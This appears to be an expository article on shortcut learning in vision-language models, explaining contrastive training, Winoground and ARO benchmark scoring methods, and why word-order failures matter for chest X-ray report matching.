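# Shortcut learning in vision-language models: word matching, compositional meaning and medical images

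## How image-text models are trained and what a shortcut is

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text and either scores how well they match or writes text about the images. People use VLMs to search photo collections by description, sort pictures into categories without labelling examples first, and answer questions about pictures. Medical researchers have built versions that detect disease on X-rays or draft radiology reports.

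Since about 2022, researchers have done a lot of work to find out how much of a sentence image-text models use. A model can do well on ordinary tests by matching the things in a picture to the words in a caption, while ignoring how the caption combines those words. In photo search this is mostly a nuisance, such as when a search for a dog chasing a cat returns a cat chasing a dog. In radiology it could be dangerous, because "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" differ by one word and call for different treatment.

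### Two families of model

A dual encoder consists of two separate networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a sentence into another vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. For an image and a text, the model outputs only a single number, the similarity of their embeddings, so it cannot write anything. To get an answer from it, someone has to write candidate texts and see which one scores highest. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*, did this with a chest X-ray model called CheXzero. For each disease they wrote a pair of prompts, such as "consolidation" and "no consolidation" (consolidation is lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material instead of air), and converted the two scores into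 a probability. That probability depends a good deal on how the model handles the word "no".

A generative VLM answers in text. Its image encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes a vector for each, and a language model processes these vectors together with the user's question or instruction. The language model then writes the answer one word at a time, computing a probability for each possible next word given the image, the instruction and the words so far. A generative VLM can therefore answer open questions, which a dual encoder cannot handle. However, its language model has also learned a great deal about which sentences are likely, independently of any picture.

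The families overlap because builders of generative VLMs often reuse the image encoder from a dual encoder or train one in the same way. If that encoder drops a detail of the image, the language model cannot recover it unless later training also changes the encoder. For text, generative models use a full language model in place of the dual encoder's text encoder. A dual encoder's weakness with word order therefore may not carry over to generative models, so experimenters have to test both.

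Five models come up again and again in the experiments:

- CLIP, from OpenAI, is a dual encoder that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.
- SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, is a dual encoder with a simpler training loss, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, introduced.
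- BiomedCLIP is a CLIP-style dual encoder that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *BiomedCLIP*, trained on 15 million figures and captions from scientific articles.
- CheXagent is a generative VLM for chest X-rays, which Chen, Varma and colleagues (2024), in *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation*, trained on 8.5 million instruction-and-answer samples.
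- MedGemma is Google's family of open medical models, whose image-reading versions are generative VLMs; *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) covers the original release, and Sellergren, Mahvar and colleagues (2026), in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, cover a newer one.

### The contrastive loss

Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each image's caption, but it learned more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted which words the caption contained, ignoring their order. For CLIP, they switched to the easier task of matching whole captions to images. This method, called contrastive training, raises the similarity of true image-text pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs in the same batch.

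The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{u})=\frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert},\qquad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}=\sum_{k=1}^{d}v_k u_k$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the image embedding, $\mathbf{u}$ is the text embedding, $d$ is how many numbers each contains, $v_k$ and $u_k$ are the $k$-th numbers in them, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths.

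Now take a batch of $N$ true pairs, and write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t s_{ji}}}\right]$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm, $e$ is its base, and $s_{ii}$ is the similarity of an image to its own caption. The first fraction is the share of probability that the model gives to the right caption when image $i$ meets all $N$ captions. The second is the share it gives to the right image when caption $i$ meets all $N$ images. The positive number $t$ sets how strongly a small difference in similarity counts. The model learns $t$ along with everything else, and many papers write it as $1/\tau$ and call $\tau$ the temperature. In CLIP, $\tau$ starts at 0.07, which makes $t$ about 14, and Radford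 and colleagues capped $t$ at 100 to keep training stable.

Suppose the batch has two pairs, $t$ is 10, and an image has similarity 0.5 to its own caption and 0.2 to the other one. The right caption gets a probability of $e^{5}/(e^{5}+e^{2})$, about 95%, and the loss term is about 0.05. If both captions had similarity 0.5, each would get a probability of 50% and the loss term would be 0.69. The loss is therefore small whenever the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others in the batch, regardless of which property of the caption makes it more similar.

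Real batches are much larger. CLIP's batches had 32,768 image-caption pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions, and each batch contained over a billion wrong pairings.

SigLIP's loss asks a separate yes-or-no question about each pairing. In the form that Zhai and colleagues give in their pseudocode, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t s_{ij}+b)}}$$

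with $z_{ij}=1$ for a true pair and $-1$ for any other, and $b$ a learned number that starts at −10 because nearly all pairings in a batch are wrong. The practical gain is in memory and speed. Both losses rest on the assumption that a caption from one pair has nothing to do with the image from another, and Zhai and colleagues admit that this is "usually noisy and imperfect".

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Only some of the rules a network could implement fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new examples from the same source, which is what a normal test set contains. This last group includes both the rule the designers intended and the shortcuts, so telling them apart requires data that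 differ systematically from the training data.

Geirhos and colleagues give the medical example of a classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image. Because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, this was enough for a reasonably good guess. On held-out scans from the same hospitals, the network would therefore appear to be detecting pneumonia from the lungs. Geirhos and colleagues stress that when two rules work equally well on the training data, the network cannot determine from that data which one its designers intended.

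*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) gives a narrower definition for contrastive training, in which a shortcut is a feature that is easy to learn and lowers the loss but may not be enough for the task. Its example is a photograph with two captions, "a couple of boats and a red car" and "a couple of boats and car on a street". An image embedding that encodes only the boats and the car may already be close enough to both captions to pick them out of a batch. In that case, leaving out the car's colour and the street would barely raise the loss.

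Whether matching words is a shortcut in either sense depends on the data. If training batches and test sets often contained pairs of captions with the same words but different meanings, a model that only matched words would do badly on both. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* that large caption datasets contain few such pairs, so a model can reach a low loss without using word order.

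### Same words, opposite findings

Consider two lines from chest X-ray reports:

> left pneumothorax, no pleural effusion
>
> left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax

A pneumothorax is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse partly or completely. A pleural effusion is fluid in that same space. The two look different on an X-ray of a standing patient because air tends to collect near the top of the chest and fluid at the bottom. Both lines use the same five words, but each reports the condition that the other rules out.

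The two lines differ in compositional meaning, the part of a sentence's meaning that depends on how its words are combined and not only on which words occur. To read either line correctly, a model has to attach "left" to one finding and "no" to the other. Bag-of-words behaviour is treating a text (or a scene) as an unordered set of concepts, and a model that behaves this way cannot tell the two lines apart. In the extreme case, a text encoder that only added up one fixed vector per word would give both lines the same embedding, and so the same cosine similarity to any X-ray.

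Unlike a bag-of-words model, CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, a network that takes the position of each word into account, so it can give the two lines different embeddings. The difference must be large enough, and in the right direction, for an X-ray with a pneumothorax to end up closer to the first line than to the second. Calling such a model "bag-of-words" is therefore a claim about how it behaves after training, which only experiments can settle.

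The usual experiment uses a hard negative, which is a wrong caption or image that differs from the right one in a small but decisive way. For an X-ray that shows a left pneumothorax and no effusion, "fracture of the right collarbone" is an easy negative because it names a finding that is not in the image. The second line above is a hard negative because every finding it names also occurs in the correct report.

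A score on such a test is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing. Chance is 50% when the model chooses between one right and one wrong caption, and 20% when one caption in five is right. A score of 46% would therefore be slightly below chance on the first kind of test and well above it on the second. A score far below chance suggests that something in the wrong captions makes the model rate them higher, since random guessing would not produce a score that low.

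### What a radiology report contains

Most of the text used to train medical VLMs already exists, because radiologists describe every scan they read. A chest X-ray report usually has a findings section, which lists what the radiologist saw, and an impression, which summarizes what the findings mean. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) presented ConVIRT, an early method for training on pairs of scans and reports, and CLIP uses a simplified version of it. This kind of contrastive image-text training was therefore used on X-rays before it became famous for its use on web photographs.

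The main public source of paired chest X-rays and reports is MIMIC-CXR, which contains 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 emergency patients at one Boston hospital (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*). ConVIRT's chest encoder, CheXzero and MedGemma were all trained on it, so the writing habits of one hospital's radiologists have shaped several models. BiomedCLIP was trained on published figures and their captions, which its developers note may describe a patient's conditions less fully than a clinical report does.

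Reports also differ from web captions in that radiologists often have to say what is absent from an image, which people rarely do when they caption a holiday photo. The doctor who ordered the scan wanted to know whether something was there, and if the report didn't mention it, the doctor couldn't tell whether the lung was fine or nobody had checked. The labels that come with MIMIC-CXR distinguish findings that were ruled out from findings that weren't mentioned. As *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* explains, they record 1 for a finding that the report affirms, 0 for one it denies, −1 for an ambiguous mention and a blank for no mention.

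Reports give the side and grade of a finding because both affect treatment. A surgeon draining a chest needs to know which side, and a small effusion may need only monitoring, while a large one needs a tube. Radiologists use hedges such as "possible" or "cannot exclude" because several conditions can produce the same shadow on an X-ray. Since doctors order many scans to follow an illness or check on a tube, reports often use words like "unchanged" and "worsening", which only make sense in comparison with an earlier image.

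Researchers who turn radiology reports into structured data have had to represent certainty, location and change over time. *RadGraph* (2021) labels each observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent, and uses links to record where it is located and which words modify it. *RadGraph2* (2023) keeps the three levels of certainty and also records how disease progresses.

Such text fits the contrastive loss rather badly. Most patients do not have a pneumothorax, so "no pneumothorax" is true of most images in a batch, yet the loss treats it as a wrong caption for all but one of them. ConVIRT, for example, draws one sentence at random from each report, and reports in its chest data average 6.0 sentences, so the sentence paired with an image can be a denial like this. Kim and Lee (2026) also point out in *Bi-MCQ* that a generic denial matches so many X-rays that a model learns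 little from pairing it with one more.

Some choices in training and testing discard clinical detail, such as which side a finding is on or how certain the radiologist was. ConVIRT randomly flips images horizontally, a standard way to add variety to a dataset. A left pneumothorax can then appear on the other side of the image while the word "left" stays in the text. *MedGemma Technical Report* describes two MIMIC-CXR classification tests, one of which counts a finding as negative if it is uncertain or if the radiology report never mentions it.

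## Winoground: two captions with the same words in a different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model can tell apart two captions that use the same words in a different order. It contains 400 groups, each with two images and two captions. In one group, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and there is a photo of each arrangement. The model has to match each caption to its image. Knowing that a photo contains plants and a lightbulb doesn't help, because both captions mention them.

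Four people with experience in vision-language research and computational linguistics made the groups by hand, writing captions as they searched Getty Images' photo library for matching pictures. They also labelled each group by what changes between its two captions. In 141 groups, two objects swap places. In 233, the words that move are verbs, adjectives, prepositions or similar words, as in "there are three people and two windows" and "there are two people and three windows". The other 26 groups involve both kinds of change, and some are close to puns, such as "it's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire".

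To measure human performance, Thrush and colleagues hired crowd workers to judge whether a single image matched a single caption. At least ten workers judged each of the 1,600 possible pairings (four per group), and the share who said yes was the human similarity score. By the strictest measure, which requires every comparison within a group to come out right, people passed 85.5% of the groups. Seeing only one pairing at a time probably lowered their score, and Thrush and colleagues suspect that people would do substantially better if they saw both images and both captions together. For example, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" both for a photo of a child holding a magnifying glass and for one of a child looking at someone through it.

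### Text, Image and Group Score

Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and number them so that caption 1 belongs to image 1 and caption 2 to image 2. A group passes the **Text** test if each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other caption:

$$s_{11}>s_{12}\quad\text{and}\quad s_{22}>s_{21}$$

It passes the **Image** test if each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other image:

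$$s_{11}>s_{21}\quad\text{and}\quad s_{22}>s_{12}$$

A group passes the Group test if it passes both the Text and Image tests. The Text Score, Image Score and Group Score are the percentages of the 400 groups that pass the corresponding test.

Suppose a model produces these similarities (the numbers are invented):

| | "there is a mug in some grass" | "there is some grass in a mug" |
|---|---|---|
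| Photo of a mug in grass | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Photo of grass in a mug | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The Text test compares scores within each row. The top photo scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, 0.30 to 0.28, and so does the bottom photo, 0.36 to 0.34, so the group passes. The Image test compares scores within each column. The right-hand caption scores higher with the correct photo, but the left-hand caption scores higher with the photo of grass in a mug, 0.34 to 0.30. The group fails the Image test and therefore the Group test.

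Random similarities would pass each of the Text and Image tests 25% of the time, because each test requires two independent comparisons to come out right, each with a 50% chance. The chance level for Group Score is 1/6, or 16.7%, because a group passes only if the two correct pairings have the two highest of the four similarities, and the six possible choices of the top two are equally likely.

A pure bag-of-words model would do worse than random guessing. It would score zero on all three tests, because the two captions would always tie and a tie counts as a failure. A model that responded to word order only slightly, and more or less at random, would have a Text Score near 25%, because tiny differences are enough to break the tie between the two captions for each photo. Its Image Score would be close to zero, because whichever photo fit the shared words better would score higher for both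 captions.

### The results in 2022

Thrush and colleagues tested twelve models, several of them in more than one version. The table shows CLIP and the versions that scored highest on each test. VinVL, UNITER and this version of FLAVA process the image and the text together at some stage, while CLIP is a dual encoder.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
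| UNITER (large) | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| FLAVA (image-text matching) | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| Crowd workers | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |

All twelve models scored below chance on Image Score and Group Score, and six scored slightly above chance on Text Score. This is roughly what we would expect from models that respond only slightly to word order. The results for groups whose two photos came from the same series also fit this pattern. Most models had a Group Score of 0 on these groups, which Thrush and colleagues read as a sign that the models always scored one of the two images higher, whatever the caption.

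CLIP did much better on the 26 groups with both kinds of change. Its Text Score was 80.77, slightly above the crowd workers' 76.92. These captions are short, and swapping the words often changes what the words themselves mean, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". A model can tell a wristwatch from a gift without working out who does what to whom, so CLIP's success here is weak evidence that it understands compositional meaning.

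Some newer models do far better, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. But they started arguments about what the groups test and how to count a pass, and both still affect how people read Winoground scores.

### Groups that need other skills

In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) examined all 400 groups and found that many require more than attention to word order. In 38 of them, the deciding detail is small, blurred or hidden in the background. In 56, at least one image is unrealistic or very unusual, and 50 have awkward or odd captions, such as "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat. Others need outside knowledge, for instance that a lizard is cold-blooded and a polar bear isn't, or that "chaud" is French for hot. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of groups need complex reasoning.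 Diwan and colleagues also found groups that are too easy in one respect, because the swapped words form a compound or an idiom, like "banana split".

That left 171 groups without any of these complications. Diwan and colleagues found that the models scored poorly on these too, so the complications alone don't explain the poor results. CLIP beat chance on all three tests only for the compounds and idioms. The objection is still right about what the overall score measures. A score of 60%, for example, can't be read as the share of word-order problems a model can solve.

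Diwan and colleagues also showed that part of the failure is separate from telling the two captions apart. They pooled all 800 captions and had CLIP rank them for each image. The right caption was in the top two for only 47.9% of images, even though a model could put it there just by matching the image to its group, without distinguishing between that group's two captions.

In another experiment, Diwan and colleagues added software-generated paraphrases of the captions, such as "a person who looks at a cat on a screen" for "a human viewing a cat on a screen". The paraphrases of the two captions in a group no longer shared all their words. If overlapping words had been the main obstacle, this should have helped, but CLIP's Group Score only rose from 9.50 to 9.75. A small classifier given only CLIP's text embeddings could match paraphrases to the right caption about ten percentage points more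 often than chance. They concluded that the main problem probably lies in connecting text with image, and not in the text encoder alone. Ten points is rather weak evidence for that conclusion, although later work on colour binding tests the same idea more directly.

One category covers groups in which a caption describes both images correctly, and it's only clear which image it belongs to once you see the alternatives. A model that scores each image-caption pair separately can't make that comparison, so even a perfect judge could fail such a group if it had to score pairs this way.

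### Scoring all four similarities together

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that Group Score makes models look worse than they are. They propose a measure called GroupMatch, which compares the two possible ways of pairing everything up. A group passes if the correct pairing has the higher total similarity:

$$s_{11}+s_{22}>s_{12}+s_{21}$$

In the mug example, the correct pairing totals 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66 and the swapped pairing totals 0.28 + 0.34 = 0.62. The group therefore passes GroupMatch, although it failed the Group test. Any group that passes the Group test also passes GroupMatch, so the GroupMatch score can never be lower than the Group score.

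GroupMatch is also much easier to pass by luck than Group Score. There are two ways to pair two images with two captions, so random guessing gets 1/2 under GroupMatch, compared with 1/6 under Group Score. With three images and three captions, the chance levels would be 1/6 and 1/60. The next table gives the results of Zhu and colleagues on Winoground, along with each score rescaled so that chance is 0% and a perfect result is 100%. A negative number means worse than chance.

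| | Group Score | From chance to perfect | GroupMatch | From chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | −11% | 60.00 | 20% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | −8% | 67.00 | 34% |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00 | −4% | 69.50 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 64% | 91.38 | 83% |

SigLIP-B16 gains almost 57 points, but the chance level also rises by 33 points. The model passes 268 of the 400 groups, while guessing would pass about 200, and the difference is too large to be explained by luck. So SigLIP-B16 does carry some information about which caption goes with which image, which Group Score did not show. But the model has covered only about a third of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, which is less than the rise from 10 to 67 suggests.

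Zhu and colleagues also say that extra training, which they call SimpleMatch, can always convert a GroupMatch score into an ordinary Group Score. The model chooses the pairing with the higher total in each group and is then trained on those choices until it reproduces them. This needs no correct answers, but it trains the model on the test images and captions. The figures of 67 and 91.38 are unconverted GroupMatch scores.

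All this relies on knowing in advance that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. A model with a clear match for one image can then match the other by elimination. This is reasonable if the task is to sort two captions between two photos, and people would do the same. But someone searching a photo collection doesn't know that exactly one photo fits the query, and a doctor with a single X-ray has no second X-ray to match with the other caption. When a test gives one image and several captions, GroupMatch and Group Score are the same, and the gain disappears.

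The assumption also matters for the claim that GPT-4.1 beat people on Winoground. The human figure of 85.5 is a Group Score, from workers who saw one pairing at a time and couldn't use elimination. GPT-4.1's Group Score was lower, at 69.75. Its 91.38 is a GroupMatch score and would have to be compared with a human GroupMatch score, which would be at least 85.5.

Zhu and colleagues extend this with Test-Time Matching, which repeats the self-training in rounds. In each round, the model pairs the images and captions in every group and trains only on the pairings with a large gap between the two totals. The required gap then shrinks for the next round. Typically the first round keeps 15% to 30% of the groups and the last one over 90%. This raised SigLIP-B16's score on Winoground from 67 to 72.5. Scores also improved on tests with one image and several captions, where the change of measure can't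 raise the score, so some of the gain comes from the training itself. A drawback is that the model has to adapt to the whole test set before anyone scores it.

They ran the same comparison on ColorSwap, a test that Burapacheep and colleagues published in 2024. It has 300 groups in the same two-by-two format, but its captions differ in which object has which colour. SigLIP-B16 scored 30.33 under Group Score, 88.00 under GroupMatch and 94.25 after Test-Time Matching. GPT-4.1 already had a Group Score of 91.08, so swapped colours seem much easier for it than Winoground's mix of relations, odd images and outside knowledge.

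### Removing what the two captions share

GroupMatch can also pass a group in which an image is more similar to the wrong caption than to its own. *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) gives an example in which the first image has a similarity of 0.4 with caption 1 and 0.2 with caption 2, and the second image has 0.3 and 0.2. Both images are more similar to caption 1, so the group fails the Text test. But it passes GroupMatch, because the similarities add up to 0.6 for the correct pairing and 0.5 for the swapped one. Anudeep and Poddar developed mean-erasure to separate wrong caption choices from other failures. The method works on the embeddings of a dual encoder without retraining the model.

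Let $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ be the image embeddings and $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$ the caption embeddings, all scaled to length 1, so that $s_{ij}=\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j$. Then split the captions into their mean and half their difference:

$$\mathbf{m}=\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{u}_1+\mathbf{u}_2),\qquad \mathbf{d}=\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{u}_1-\mathbf{u}_2)$$

Caption 1 is $\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{d}$ and caption 2 is $\mathbf{m}-\mathbf{d}$. With $a_i=\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{m}$ and $b_i=\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}$, the similarities become

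$$s_{i1}=a_i+b_i,\qquad s_{i2}=a_i-b_i$$

The number $a_i$ measures how well image $i$ fits what the captions have in common, such as mugs and grass. The number $b_i$ is positive if the image prefers caption 1 and negative if it prefers caption 2. In these terms, the tests are:

$$\text{Text: } b_1>0>b_2\qquad \text{Image: } b_1-b_2>|a_1-a_2|\qquad \text{GroupMatch: } b_1-b_2>0$$

In the mug example, $a_1$ is 0.29 and $a_2$ is 0.35, while $b_1$ is 0.01 and $b_2$ is −0.01. Each photo scores higher with the right caption, but the $b$'s differ by only 0.02, while the $a$'s differ by 0.06. The group fails the Image test because one photo matches mugs and grass in general better than the other does.

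Mean-erasure removes from each image embedding the part that points in the direction of $\mathbf{m}$:

$$\mathbf{v}_i'=\mathbf{v}_i-(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\hat{\mathbf{m}})\,\hat{\mathbf{m}},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{m}}=\frac{\mathbf{m}}{\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert}$$

Because both captions have length 1, $\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{d}=\tfrac{1}{4}(\lVert\mathbf{u}_1\rVert^2-\lVert\mathbf{u}_2\rVert^2)=0$. The two directions are at right angles, so taking out the part along $\mathbf{m}$ leaves $b_i$ as it was. After rescaling the image embeddings to length 1, the new similarities are

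$$s_{i1}'=\frac{b_i}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_i'\rVert},\qquad s_{i2}'=-\frac{b_i}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_i'\rVert}$$

Dividing by a positive length can't change a sign, so the same caption still scores higher for each image, and Text Score stays the same. If a group passes the Text test, $b_1$ is positive and $b_2$ is negative, so caption 1 has a positive similarity to image 1 and a negative one to image 2, and caption 2 has the reverse. Each caption is then more similar to its own image, so the group also passes the Image test. A group that fails the Text test fails the Group test by definition. Group Score after mean-erasure therefore equals the original Text Score.

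CLIP ViT-B/32's Group Score rose from 9% to 31%, or from 36 groups to 124. Anudeep and Poddar found gains of 21 to 27 points across five CLIP and SigLIP models on Winoground, and 24 to 33 points on ColorSwap. In the remaining 69% of Winoground groups, ViT-B/32 scores the wrong caption higher for at least one image, so no method can fix those groups without changing which caption scores higher.

Since Group Score now equals Text Score, random guessing would get 25%, or 100 groups, so CLIP's 31%, or 124 groups, is only slightly better than guessing. On the 233 groups where verbs, adjectives or prepositions change places, CLIP got 22.7%, which is no better than guessing. GroupMatch counted a group as correct when the correct pairing had the higher total score. With CLIP ViT-B/32, this happens in 258 groups, but in 134 of them one of the images scores higher with the wrong caption.

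Zhu and colleagues are right that a Group Score below chance doesn't mean a model has no information about word order. In 60% of CLIP's failures on the Image test, the correct pairing had the higher total score, and CLIP failed only because one image fitted the shared content better. But a model that mostly matches words would also behave this way, and once the shared content is removed, CLIP's choice between the captions is weak.

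Mean-erasure also can't simply be added to a search engine, because it requires both candidate captions. When Anudeep and Poddar removed the mean of an unrelated pair of captions, Group Score fell to 7%. They also tried captions that CLIP retrieved for each image. Group Score reached 14.5% with two retrieved captions but was below the original 9% with sixteen. They therefore recommend mean-erasure for diagnosing a model's failures.

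### Generative models

A generative VLM doesn't output a similarity score, so researchers usually ask it whether the image shows what the caption describes and use the probability of "yes" as $s_{ij}$. The three tests are otherwise unchanged.

Generative models don't always do well on Winoground. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, SmolVLM-256M, a very small generative model, had a Group Score of 7.25, the same as CLIP-B16. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a larger model from 2023, did better, with a Text Score of 46.75 and a Group Score of 30.0 in tests by Anudeep and Poddar. LLaVA uses the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, which had a Text Score of 28.25 as a dual encoder, but LLaVA's language model works with the separate patch vectors instead of CLIP's single embedding per image. LLaVA's higher score suggests that the patch vectors contain useful detail that the single embedding loses or that CLIP's comparison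 doesn't use, although LLaVA also has a much stronger text model.

The highest Group Score for an open model comes from Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 62.8. Bhattacharya then used software to break each caption into triples of subject, relation and object, had the model keep the triples it could see in the image, and asked for a verdict based on those. This raised the score to 66.0, a gain of about 13 groups, which is small enough that it may not hold up in a repeat. The results also call for caution because Bhattacharya describes Qwen's scoring in two incompatible ways, as a similarity of embeddings and as a yes-or-no probability, and gives the chance level for Group Score as 6.3% when it is 16.7%.

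Bhattacharya also swapped the subject and object within the captions, and Qwen's Group Score dropped from 62.8 to 43.0. If a model relied fully on who does what to whom, its score should fall sharply after the swap, because many correct captions would become wrong. Qwen seems to use word order, but not consistently. However, many Winoground captions don't differ by a simple exchange of subject and object, so the expected drop is unclear.

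GPT-4.1's 69.75 is higher still. It is 11 points above the 58.75 that Zhu and colleagues give as the previous record, which researchers got from GPT-4V with specially designed prompts, but almost 16 points below the crowd workers. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and there appears to be no published Winoground Group Score for GPT-5 or the flagship models that came after it. One obstacle is that GPT-5 didn't give users the word probabilities this kind of scoring needs, which is why Zhu and colleagues stayed with GPT-4.1.

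*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) reports plain accuracy on Winoground, which is how often a model selects the right image or caption. Chance on that measure is 50%, so 60% accuracy is a much weaker result than a Group Score of 60%.

The closest evidence for a newer model concerns putting a scene together rather than word order. For *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about 93 pictures, including questions about positions, counts and which object has which property. They showed models each picture either whole or as separate layers, with one object per layer in its original position. GPT-5.6-Luna answered 69.3% of the questions correctly with the whole picture and 64.2% with the layers. For Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller open model, accuracy fell from 65.6% to 44.3%. Both models were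 shown all the objects either way, so they did worse with the layers because they were less able to work out how the objects fit together, and this affected the smaller model far more.

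## Shuffled captions: the ARO benchmark and training on hard negatives

Winoground's 400 groups are too few and too mixed to show which kinds of word combination a model gets wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark with more than 50,000 test cases. They used software to generate the captions from existing photo collections instead of writing them by hand. They also investigated why models make these errors and tested a way to reduce them.

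### The four tests

Two of the tests use Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photos in which people have labeled the objects, their properties and the relations between them. The relation test has 23,937 cases and covers 48 relations, such as "sitting on" and "behind". The model chooses between a caption like "the horse is eating the grass" and the same caption with the two objects swapped. The attribution test has 28,748 cases and swaps two properties instead, so "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". Random guessing would score 50% on both tests.

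Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried to avoid the kind of difficulty that complicates Winoground. They used only objects that take up at least a quarter of the photo's width and height, and they cropped each photo to the two objects in question. They also removed relations such as "next to", which would make both captions true.

The other two tests, COCO Order and Flickr30k Order, use two standard collections of everyday photos with five captions per photo. The model has to pick the correct caption over four scrambled versions of it, so chance is 20%. The first version shuffles the nouns and adjectives, which could turn "a blue ball behind a green chair" into "a green chair behind a blue ball". The second shuffles all the other words. The third splits the caption into groups of three words and reorders the groups, and the fourth reorders the words inside each group.

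These are the results from 2022, in percent:

| | Relations | Attributes | COCO Order | Flickr30k Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59 | 62 | 46.0 | 59.5 |
| BLIP | 59 | 88 | 32.1 | 36.9 |
| X-VLM | 73 | 87 | 36.2 | 47.3 |
| FLAVA | 24 | 73 | 3.9 | 12.9 |
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

On relations, every model except X-VLM was near or below chance. BLIP and X-VLM did well on attributes, while CLIP was only 12 points above guessing. CLIP did best on the two order tests, at two to three times the chance level, so its text encoder clearly registers word order to some extent. (Many of the wrong captions are also implausible as sentences, which causes problems of its own.)

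FLAVA scored 24% on relations, far below chance, and on "eating" it chose the wrong caption every time. A model that treated captions as bags of words would score near chance, so FLAVA must respond to word order, but it usually favors the wrong order.

The relation scores in the table are averages in which each of the 48 relations counts equally, but "to the left of" and "to the right of" make up 15,482 of the 23,937 cases. All four models scored between 49% and 52% on these two relations. If every case counted equally, a model that guessed on left and right and got everything else correct would score only 68%.

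### Retrieval with shuffled words and shuffled images

Models' difficulty with combining words may have gone unnoticed because image-text models were usually tested on retrieval, in which the model ranks all captions in a test set for each photo, or all photos for each caption. Recall@1 is how often a correct match comes first. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that models can do well on this test without using word order, so they ran it again with the words in the captions shuffled.

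In one version, they shuffled all the words in every caption, so that "the grass is eating the horse" might become "eating the grass is horse the". In another, they kept the captions intact but cut each photo into nine patches and shuffled the patches. The next table gives Recall@1 for finding a caption for a photo. The COCO test set has 5,000 photos and the Flickr30k one has 1,000.

| | COCO, intact | Words shuffled | Patches shuffled | Flickr30k, intact | Words shuffled | Patches shuffled |
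|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 78.4 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| BLIP | 81.4 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 97.2 | 90.2 | 87.5 |
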